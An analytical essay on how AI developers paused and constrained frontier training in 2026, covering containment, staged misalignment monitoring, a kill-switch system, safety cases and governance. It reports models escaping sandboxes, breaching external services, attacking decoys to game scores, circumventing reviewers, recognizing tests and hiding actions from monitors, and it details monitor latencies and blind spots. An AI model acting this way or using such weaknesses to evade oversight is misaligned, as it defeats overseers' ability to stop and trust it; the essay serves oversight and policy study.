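If Anthropic's pause had already lasted several weeks by the end of August, it probably began before the Axios article of 19 August. Anthropic may have regarded it as too narrow to compare with OpenAI's pause of RL training on its latest models. Still, the two companies took rather similar steps, and OpenAI was more open about them at the time. In February, Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause, so it seems to have acted at its own discretion.

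### Four different things called a pause

News reports used "pause" for all of these decisions, although the companies stopped very different amounts of work.

| When (2026) | What stopped | What continued | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | OpenAI's container service for training; frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Other research, then workloads OpenAI had checked | Hugging Face attack |
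| Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | OpenAI's RL training on its latest models intended for release | Some other research | Mainly the Hugging Face attack |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra work that did | Tests of Astra's hacking skill |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra |
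| July and August | Anthropic's external cyber tests and higher-risk RL environments | Other training | Apparently, breaches during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use with tools, for OpenAI's most capable models | Less capable models | Escape through DNS |

A company that stopped all training would produce no new dangerous models during the stop. No company in the table did this. The September pause came closest, since much of a modern model's RL training uses tools.

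A company that stops one training run can still build a model of about the same strength in another. Stopping a single run can make sense when that run is unusually large or when something is wrong with that particular model, as with the one OpenAI abandoned after the September escape.

The pauses of 20 July and 7 August stopped only certain kinds of workload. A rule against running code in an insecure cluster removes one way for a model to escape but lets the model keep learning in a more secure cluster. This costs the company less than a complete stop, but it protects people only if the company correctly identifies which workloads are dangerous. In July, OpenAI had thought this test could run without monitoring.

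Withholding a release does not necessarily slow training. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, it planned to continue training from the same base model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both preferred the word "pacing". Altman said in September that pacing does not mean stopping, and that OpenAI would accept slower progress than it could make, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Axios reported in August that neither company was stopping.

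Only the pause of 7 August clearly started with a capability test. The others followed incidents, at least in part. A baseline should work the other way round, because thresholds are set in advance so that developers can act before anything goes wrong. Timing may partly explain this, since the attack came less than four weeks before the finding about Astra, and OpenAI said that the two together had made its safety work more urgent. But the September escape also happened under rules that OpenAI had just tightened, and the company stopped only after a model had reached the internet.

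### Whether OpenAI kept its rule with Astra

The 2025 rule, read literally, required OpenAI to halt further development of Astra until the company had specified a Critical standard. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused but that some training and evaluations met the new requirements. It did not say it had stopped developing the model. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when the rule took effect and what counts as a standard.

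OpenAI could argue that the rule took effect only on 1 September, when it declared Astra Critical. It published a description of the safeguards that such a model needs on the same day, so the rule would not have required a pause. This argument doesn't fit well with OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. It also doesn't fit with the reports at the time. Axios reported on 7 August that the framework required the slowdown, and Fortune on 18 August that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical.

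A better defence is that OpenAI's new security requirements were the Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI listed stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It stopped the work that didn't meet these requirements and allowed the rest. The 2025 rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish its standard or put it in the framework.

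On that reading, OpenAI kept the rule, but this was very easy to do, because the company could end the halt the same day by listing what it intended to require. It is also doubtful that the list was complete. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident and had started to implement them, so at least some of this work was still in progress while Astra's training continued.

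OpenAI's conduct in August fits the 2023 rule better. It continued work where it thought the safeguards were good enough, stopped work where they weren't, and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, much as the old exemption for safety work would have allowed. The 2023 rule would also have required dependable evidence that Astra wouldn't start Critical-level tasks by itself. OpenAI had some evidence from a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But this evidence is not very dependable, because Astra often recognizes tests.

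OpenAI has come close to saying that it followed its procedure, but has not quite said so. On 1 September it said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework, but that statement doesn't address whether Astra's training should have continued in the first half of August.

OpenAI was still writing the expected update to its Preparedness Framework when it rated Astra Critical, so the April 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 was not that update, because OpenAI said in it that it would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework alongside the legal framework.

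OpenAI also does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework or anything it calls a Critical standard as of early December 2026. On 29 September it released guidelines for safer RL training and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so they could replace only part of the missing standard.

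On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed safety standards that all developers would share. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before taking a model past each of a series of thresholds. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, according to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's own rule had the same kind of gap in 2025.

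Altman has argued that the older frameworks served their purpose but mainly concerned the deployment of finished models. Most of their text does concern deployment, but both versions of OpenAI's framework also had a rule for development. The 2025 version did not settle the question in August because OpenAI had not yet decided what a Critical model would need.

OpenAI clearly slowed Astra down, somewhat to its own disadvantage, and nobody has shown that it trained Astra after 7 August without extra protection. Outsiders can't tell whether it had a complete Critical standard while that training continued. The company could settle this by publishing the standard with sensitive details removed, the date it adopted the standard, and a list of the Astra runs that continued in August.

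## Development restrictions: what must be in place while training goes on

OpenAI resumed training after each of its pauses in 2026, so for most of the year the development restriction worked as a set of conditions on training. In practice, the safeguards that OpenAI's 2025 framework requires during the development of a Critical model have three parts. Containment limits what the model can reach. Monitoring checks for harmful actions so that somebody can stop them. Evidence of alignment gives the company reason to expect that the model won't attempt such actions.

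According to its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring in research because it can't yet be sure of a model's alignment. Training keeps changing the model, so last week's good test result may not hold for this week's version.

When employees use a model internally, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, together with outside controls that can block particular actions, because very tight containment would make the model useless for the job. A model that helps with the company's code, for example, needs access to that code. According to the company's safety overview, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. ITHome adds that at this stage OpenAI watches especially for data leaks and attempts to get around security restrictions.

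### Barriers between a model and the internet

In a typical RL run, the model writes programs and the training system runs them to see whether they work. There are too many for anyone to read before they run. OpenAI runs them in sandboxes, which restrict what each program may do, for example by denying it access to most files. But many sandboxes share the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so a program that exploits a flaw in that core can escape the sandbox.

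A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, which makes it harder for an agent to reach the physical computer. An agent that takes over the simulated operating system still controls only the simulation. To get out, it also needs a flaw in the software that runs the simulation. OpenAI's tests with GPT-6 Cyber showed that such flaws exist.

OpenAI also cuts the entire cluster off from the internet, so an agent that controls a physical computer has no direct route out. It now considers it irresponsible to train frontier models with live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

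A model in training needs material from outside its sandbox, because it can't practise programming without software packages or research without web pages. Developers can supply stored copies through internal services, but many sandboxes may share one service, and an agent that takes it over may gain whatever access the service has. In July the agents used a shared service to exchange messages. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that they later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

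A shared service that connects to both the sandboxes and the internet can make the other barriers almost useless, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three barriers, and that these chances are independent. It would get through all three about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125). If it also has a 5% chance of taking over the shared service, its overall chance of escape rises to slightly more than 5%.

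In August OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not be enough to give access to the internet. It had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced "standing privileges", permissions an account keeps even when it isn't using them. It also required stronger isolation for software that only processes a model's output, since a malicious output might take over the program that reads it.

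The escape of 20 September suggests that this work was incomplete, because one configuration error was apparently enough to give a model limited access. The principle is still right, but it is difficult to apply to a large research cluster, where engineers keep adding services and changing settings, and any of those changes might open an untested path.

OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack the system continuously. They try to reach the internet, cross other security boundaries, and contact agents the system is supposed to isolate them from. Agents that can contact each other can pool their discoveries, as about 1,200 did in July.

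However, the company has to let a new model attack the barriers to find out whether they would hold it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from the current training run for this, after a safety analysis, and testing every service the model could access. If a checkpoint fails to break through, that is still weak evidence that the barriers will hold later checkpoints, which may be better at hacking.

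### From an odd signal to a person on call

Many safety controls check an agent's actions one at a time. OpenAI argued in July that this is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days, because a series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. The model that posted its results to GitHub against instructions first spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, and any single command from that hour might have looked like ordinary debugging.

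OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated stages, numbered from zero. The early stages need little computing power and can cover a great deal of activity, while the later ones use more on fewer cases. The table draws on accounts of the system from Diario TI and from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Stage | What it examines | What it does |
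|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the numbers the model computes as it works | Passes on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools | Looks for deception, unauthorized actions and manipulation of tests |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task | Reconstructs what happened, running code in isolation if necessary |
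| 3: automated investigation | In sensitive work, network logs and other records | Compares them with the transcript and decides whether to alert a person |
| People on call | The alert and the evidence behind it | Dismiss the alert or stop the run |

OpenAI uses two kinds of investigating agent. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it did no damage.

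The comparison with network logs is useful because the other stages depend heavily on the agent's transcript. If a program the agent started makes a connection that the transcript doesn't mention, the logs may still show it.

OpenAI sends the random 5% to the reviewer because it is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes missed one kind completely, the sample would have about a 50% chance of including at least one case after 14 occurrences, and about a 90% chance after 45. The sample is therefore a good way to discover a common problem, but it offers little protection against a rare one that does serious harm the first time.

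Each stage can also miss a real case. If three stages each forwarded 90% of the real cases they received, and their mistakes were independent, only 73% would reach a person. Dropping one stage would raise this to 81%, but the remaining stages would have more work. In August OpenAI described activation classifiers as the start of the whole process, but by October frontier RL runs and employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent, were bypassing the classifiers and going straight to the reviewer model.

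The reviewer checks these runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up memory. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

The biggest improvement since July is probably in coverage. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The test that went wrong was in neither group, so even a mediocre monitor on that test would have been more useful than an excellent one elsewhere. For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI now monitors every RL run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools.

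OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds a 20% computing overhead, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overhead for the company as a whole is unknown. If OpenAI monitored half of the computing power it uses to run models, for example, the overhead would be about 10% of that total. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

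### How long it takes to stop a run

An alert helps only if somebody can act on it in time. OpenAI has published figures for several steps, each with a different starting point.

| Step | OpenAI's figure | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Review of recent activity in a frontier RL run | At most 30 minutes (planned) | At the previous check |
| Alert to staff | Within 30 minutes (target) | When the monitoring system picks up the activity |
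| Decision on the most serious alerts | Pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | When the system pages the teams |
| End of the model's output | At most 35 seconds | When the order to stop arrives |

If every step took the full time, a run could continue for about 90 minutes after a harmful action. A 90-minute delay would have been short enough in July, when more than 30 hours passed between the first escape and the breach of Hugging Face. It could be much too long if a model already had a way out, since a fast connection can transfer a terabyte of weights within minutes.

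OpenAI tested the system by replaying its records of the July incident with the new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

This is fairly good evidence that monitoring would have caught that attack, which lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents. It is weaker evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI knew exactly what had happened when it improved the monitors. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. Live agents might also react to being watched, which agents in a recording can't do.

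The escape of 20 September was a better test of detection, because it was real and OpenAI didn't know about it in advance. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, but more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the run, so the quick alert did much less good than it should have.

On 9 November OpenAI announced a system for stopping research jobs more reliably. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central register of all the research jobs that use the company's models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system or a researcher cancels its number in Control Room,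 and the engine then rejects the job's further requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store that lets the engines handle requests without querying Control Room each time. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject all requests, so an agent couldn't keep itself running by disabling Control Room.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because researchers constantly write and change the code for individual jobs, and one forgotten check could leave a job with no way to stop it. The engines' code varies much less, so a small team can inspect it. This design is sensible, and it would have helped in September if the delay came from a faulty stopping mechanism, but much less if the people reviewing the alert were unsure whether to stop the run.

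Control Room also stops only the model. The rest of the job may keep running without further model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program that an agent had already written and started might continue, and containment would have to restrict it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

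### Evidence that a model won't try

Containment and monitoring are precautions in case a model misbehaves. A developer also wants to know how likely misbehavior is and to make it less likely.

Safe training includes avoiding accidental rewards for bad behaviour. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends using both agents and people to clean up training tasks, and penalizing models that try to hack the test environment. But OpenAI advises against showing a model's written reasoning to the automated graders that set its reward. A model penalized for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway, which would deprive monitors of one of their best sources of evidence.

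OpenAI's most striking evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The company ran the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of them impossible, in a simulation of the original environment. It added decoys to the surrounding security systems, and a model could attack these decoys to try to raise its score without solving the task. Safeguards could observe the model but not stop it.

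GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of runs, according to OpenAI's September post. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's commands during office work. The model could stop, look for a safer method, try something similar, or exploit a badly configured setting to get round the reviewer. The last two counted as failures. Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

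OpenAI's post reports zero attempts but doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, about 36 agents would attack things they shouldn't in a test with 1,200 agents, like the one in July.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. With so many tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so part of the difference could be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

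The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got nearly the opposite result. On 28 September 2026, it reported that in 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. The attack was fully simulated and hit targets outside the assigned task. According to Help Net Security, Astra did this despite instructions not to.

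| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with decoys nearby | A simulation with out-of-scope targets that the model could reach through a supply-chain attack |
| Version of Astra | Not specified | Pre-release |
| Safeguards | Could observe but not intervene | OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off |
| What counted | An attempt to reach a decoy | A completed attack |
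| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| Astra | None | 29.2% |

AISI counted completed attacks, so its result depends on skill as well as willingness. The test doesn't establish that Astra is more willing to attack than Sol, because Sol could have tried just as often and succeeded about a fifth as often. But Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of AISI's runs, and a difference in skill can't explain why it tried so often there and never in OpenAI's test.

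AISI may have had an earlier version of the model, from before OpenAI finished its alignment training. Astra often recognizes tests, and may also have recognized the decoys as one. Or it may have learned to avoid the shortcut that caused the July incident without learning to stay within its task in general. This last explanation is plausible because OpenAI built its test after that incident and had already used lessons from it to improve its safety work.

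AISI's finding deserves more weight in deciding whether training may continue, because a model that attacks in only one kind of situation can still cause an incident. The finding is relevant even though the classifiers were missing, since they mainly protect customers' use of the model and OpenAI was not using its customer safeguards in the July test. OpenAI's results support continued training behind strong barriers with monitors running, but on their own they would be a poor reason to relax the barriers or the monitoring.

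### What a safety case adds

The three parts are hard to judge separately because the containment a model needs may depend on how well aligned it is. A model with doubtful alignment, for example, might be safe enough in a very secure cluster. A safety case is supposed to combine the evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes training.

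Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill many people. The operator of a British nuclear power station must write one before it starts the reactor. The case identifies what could go wrong, such as a loss of cooling, and describes the equipment that would prevent an accident or limit the harm. Calculations, inspections and test records support each step of the argument. An independent regulator examines the case, and the operator must revise it when the plant changes. Aviation safety cases follow the same pattern, for example by arguing that an aircraft can still land after one of its hydraulic systems fails.

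OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

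For an RL run, the main claim might be that the model won't cause severe harm outside the cluster before the next review. One argument would be that the model can't get out, supported by the results of attacks on the barriers. Another would be that staff would stop it in time if it did, supported by replays and drills. A third would be that it probably won't try, supported by tests such as the one with the decoys. A reader could see, for instance, that the second argument depends on monitors that might miss hidden reasoning, and decide whether the first is strong enough to make up for that.

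People who want to start a training run have an obvious reason to find the argument for it convincing. Requiring another team to write down the best reasons against the run helps counter this bias, if the decision-makers read both documents.

OpenAI also wants several senior people to review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run, so one worried executive could stop it without winning a majority. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The research managers in charge would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to care about safety as well as the schedule.

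If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. This guards against a missed page at night, but it wouldn't necessarily have shortened the September incident, because a reviewer acknowledged that alert within three minutes. A second automatic deadline, for resolving the alert, would cover such cases. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August sets that deadline for the most serious alerts but relies on staff to pause the run.

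Two of the other recommendations would help after something has gone wrong. OpenAI suggests storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit, so that investigators can trust them. It also wants developers to be able to trace where they have used a model's output. If a misaligned model has written training data or graded another model's work, stopping its run doesn't remove its influence on other models.

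The guidelines soon had some practical effect. By November, Control Room required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A job without authorization gets no output from the model, so the safety case is harder to skip. But Control Room can check only that someone has approved the case, not that it is sound. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had described full safety cases as something to work towards, so many of the approved documents are probably much simpler than a reactor's safety case.

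thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that they would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI implemented them fully. That seems fair. In July the company ran a dangerous test without its misalignment monitors, and merely having to write down how it would notice an escape might have exposed the gap.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety and law at the University of York, want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Their definition of a safety case is hard to apply to training runs. An aircraft's design stays the same from one flight to the next, so an engineer can argue that a particular aircraft is acceptably safe to fly in stated conditions. But training changes the model, so a safety case written at the start describes a different system from the one that exists a week later.

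OpenAI also has weaker evidence than a nuclear engineer, who may have decades of records on how often a type of pump fails. It has a few incidents and many tests that the model may recognize as tests. Putting this evidence into a formal argument makes it easier to see what is missing, but doesn't supply it.

Even mature industries can write bad safety cases. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that has already decided to start a training run could easily make the same mistake.

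Because the model changes during training, developers could give each safety case an expiry condition. A case might cover a run only until a checkpoint exceeds a set score on a hacking test or recognizes more than a set share of its alignment tests as tests. The run would then pause while the team used the new checkpoint to attack the barriers and revised the case. OpenAI's guidelines recommend something close to the second condition, which is to track how often models recognize tests and set thresholds that block further progress.

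## Who decides, which exceptions are allowed and what outsiders can enforce

Tests and safety cases inform a decision, but someone still has to make it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides.

### From the advisory group to the board

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Leadership can reject the recommendation and accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by delaying.

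| Who | What they can do | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, more tests or better safeguards | The leadership |
| Leadership (the chief executive or a designated person) | Approve or reject a release, accept the remaining risk, act without the group | The board |
| Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Demand reports, review decisions, reverse them or order a different course | Nobody inside the company |

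The leadership also appoints the group's members, to one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who objected too often might not be reappointed. The group still has some influence, because OpenAI records its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If the chief executive ignored a warning, staff might find out.

The board can overrule the chief executive, but this helps only if the damage can be undone. The board could take Astra offline, since the model runs on servers OpenAI controls, but it couldn't recall published weights or undo an attack by a model in training. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the safety committee could halt a release even where the company's thresholds would allow it. The committee can use this power to prevent harm, but only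 if it learns of a problem in time and is willing to act.

Changes to the framework follow the same path, from the advisory group to the leadership, so the person who decides whether OpenAI has met a rule can also change the rule unless the board objects. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs are stricter on this point because they would give each of several senior reviewers a veto.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board, which makes them more independent than OpenAI's advisory group. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal councils for approval. At all three companies, employees make the initial decision.

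In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues examined what the framework requires, encourages and merely allows. They found that it calls for testing only a small minority of the risks in a large catalogue of AI dangers, and that it lets the chief executive release very dangerous systems.

This seems right as a reading of the text. The framework often states what High models "must" have, but the leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough and can accept the remaining risk. But the study is not evidence of how OpenAI behaves. In 2026 the company held back training runs and cancelled a model, even though it could probably have interpreted its rules in a way that let it continue.

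### When another developer is less careful

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards because of what a competitor does. The exception applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, under three conditions:

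- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is strongest when applied to misuse. If anyone can download a model that will help plan a cyberattack, a strict filter on an equally capable OpenAI model protects people less than it did before. The filter still annoys honest users, so relaxing it might be sensible.

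It works much less well for theft and for models that act on their own. An OpenAI agent that breaks out of a test is no less dangerous because a rival is careless. But the exception covers "the level of safeguards" in a capability area, not only safeguards against misuse. OpenAI could argue that the condition about overall risk rules out such cases, but OpenAI would also decide whether it does.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It only partly succeeds, because it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer with a comparable model. If that developer removes another safeguard, OpenAI's minimum falls again. Several companies with the same exception could all lower their safeguards in response, as long as each stayed slightly more protective than that developer.

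OpenAI would have to announce any use of this exception, and it instead defended Astra's release by arguing that the safeguards were sufficient. But competition can also affect a decision without an announcement, because the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a rival's carelessness could make a weaker safeguard look sufficient without anyone formally lowering a requirement.

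### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's version 2.2 made a firmer promise to pause training if a model turned out to need stronger security than the company had, until that security was in place. This promise also had an exception, in a footnote. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

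Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It instead offered plans for its own safety work, regular risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4, from July, kept this approach.

Anthropic can still pause work when it chooses, but nobody can now point to a promise and ask why it hasn't. It paused some of its riskier training in the summer and delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

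### Whether a developer should stop alone

The argument against one developer stopping on its own is that other companies will continue. A careful developer that stops may lose customers, researchers and influence on regulation, and a less careful one may build the next generation of models.

This argument assumes that the leading company determines the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 2% if a careful company leads and 10% if a careless one does. If the two are equally likely to lead, the average risk is 6%. If the careful company stops alone, the careless one leads and the risk rises to 10%.

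But a company that stops may persuade the other to stop too. If the probability of this is *p*, and the risk is only 1% if both stop, then the risk after the careful company stops is *p* × 1% + (1 − *p*) × 10%, which is less than 6% when *p* is above about 44%. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about stopping because they have different views of how rivals would react.

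The calculation also assumes that only the leader matters. This is plausible for some risks, such as one company using a very powerful model to dominate the others, but it describes accidents poorly. If two companies each have an independent 3% chance of a serious escape this year, the chance of at least one is about 6%, and either company can halve it by stopping. The Hugging Face attack was this kind of risk, since a halt at OpenAI would have prevented it whatever Anthropic or Google did.

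A rule that allows exceptions for competition may fail when models are most dangerous, because that may also be when they are most valuable and competition is probably fiercest. Most developers also think of themselves as the careful one, so each can cite the others as its reason to continue.

The pauses of 2026 provide a little evidence of how pausing affects a developer's ability to compete. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI still released two new Astra-generation products in November, so a short pause evidently didn't stop it from competing. We can't infer from this how much a year-long pause would set it back.

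On balance, a developer has a good reason to stop alone when its own model might escape or its weights might be stolen, because those risks depend little on what its rivals do. The argument that stopping would lose the developer its lead is more serious for a long halt. Even then, it is a better argument for promising to stop if others do than for making no promise.

### Thresholds that every laboratory would share

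OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to that conditional promise on 22 November 2026. He suggested that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He warned that AI might speed up its own development as early as 2027, but didn't give a first limit or a date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

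Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's post on keeping people in control. They proposed requiring adequate safeguards at each threshold and limiting how far AI can surpass people, with limits that could rise over time. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

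To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, if the model gives the *i*-th token a probability *p*ᵢ before seeing it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a shared limit would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

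Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. It falls fairly smoothly as models improve, and it doesn't require experts to agree on what counts as dangerous. A developer can also measure it during training, before anyone has taught the model to use tools.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(250/200), or about 13.5. The second looks much worse although it predicts the passage equally well. Developers could fix this by dividing the total log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to use the same text and make sure no model had seen it in training.

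A harder problem, which Pachocki also concedes, is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay within the limit while using reinforcement learning (RL) to make its models far better at long tasks, including hacking. Both of OpenAI's best-known escapes in 2026 happened during RL training or agent testing, so a limit on perplexity alone would leave out much of what the development restriction is meant to cover.

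OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, which is a useful start. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI accepts that interpreting any shared standard will require some judgement.

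An outside body could solve part of this by running the same measurements on every company's models, using text it keeps secret. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for a mechanism to connect national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. An industry body could write such standards without waiting for a treaty, but it would still need a way to make a company comply when compliance was expensive.

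Legislation could provide that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented legislative proposals on the pace of AI development a few hours before OpenAI's post. Business Standard expected the Democrats' gains in the November elections to renew the debate in Congress, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI says it has given independent groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Under its 2025 framework, though, OpenAI seeks outside tests only when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

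Such tests can reveal a dangerous skill or a weak filter, but not that a company is running 1,200 agents without its usual monitors, because the testers see only the model. Embedded assessors, who work inside the developer with access to its systems and staff, are supposed to find such problems.

OpenAI tried outside review on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for Codex agents to act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators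 couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

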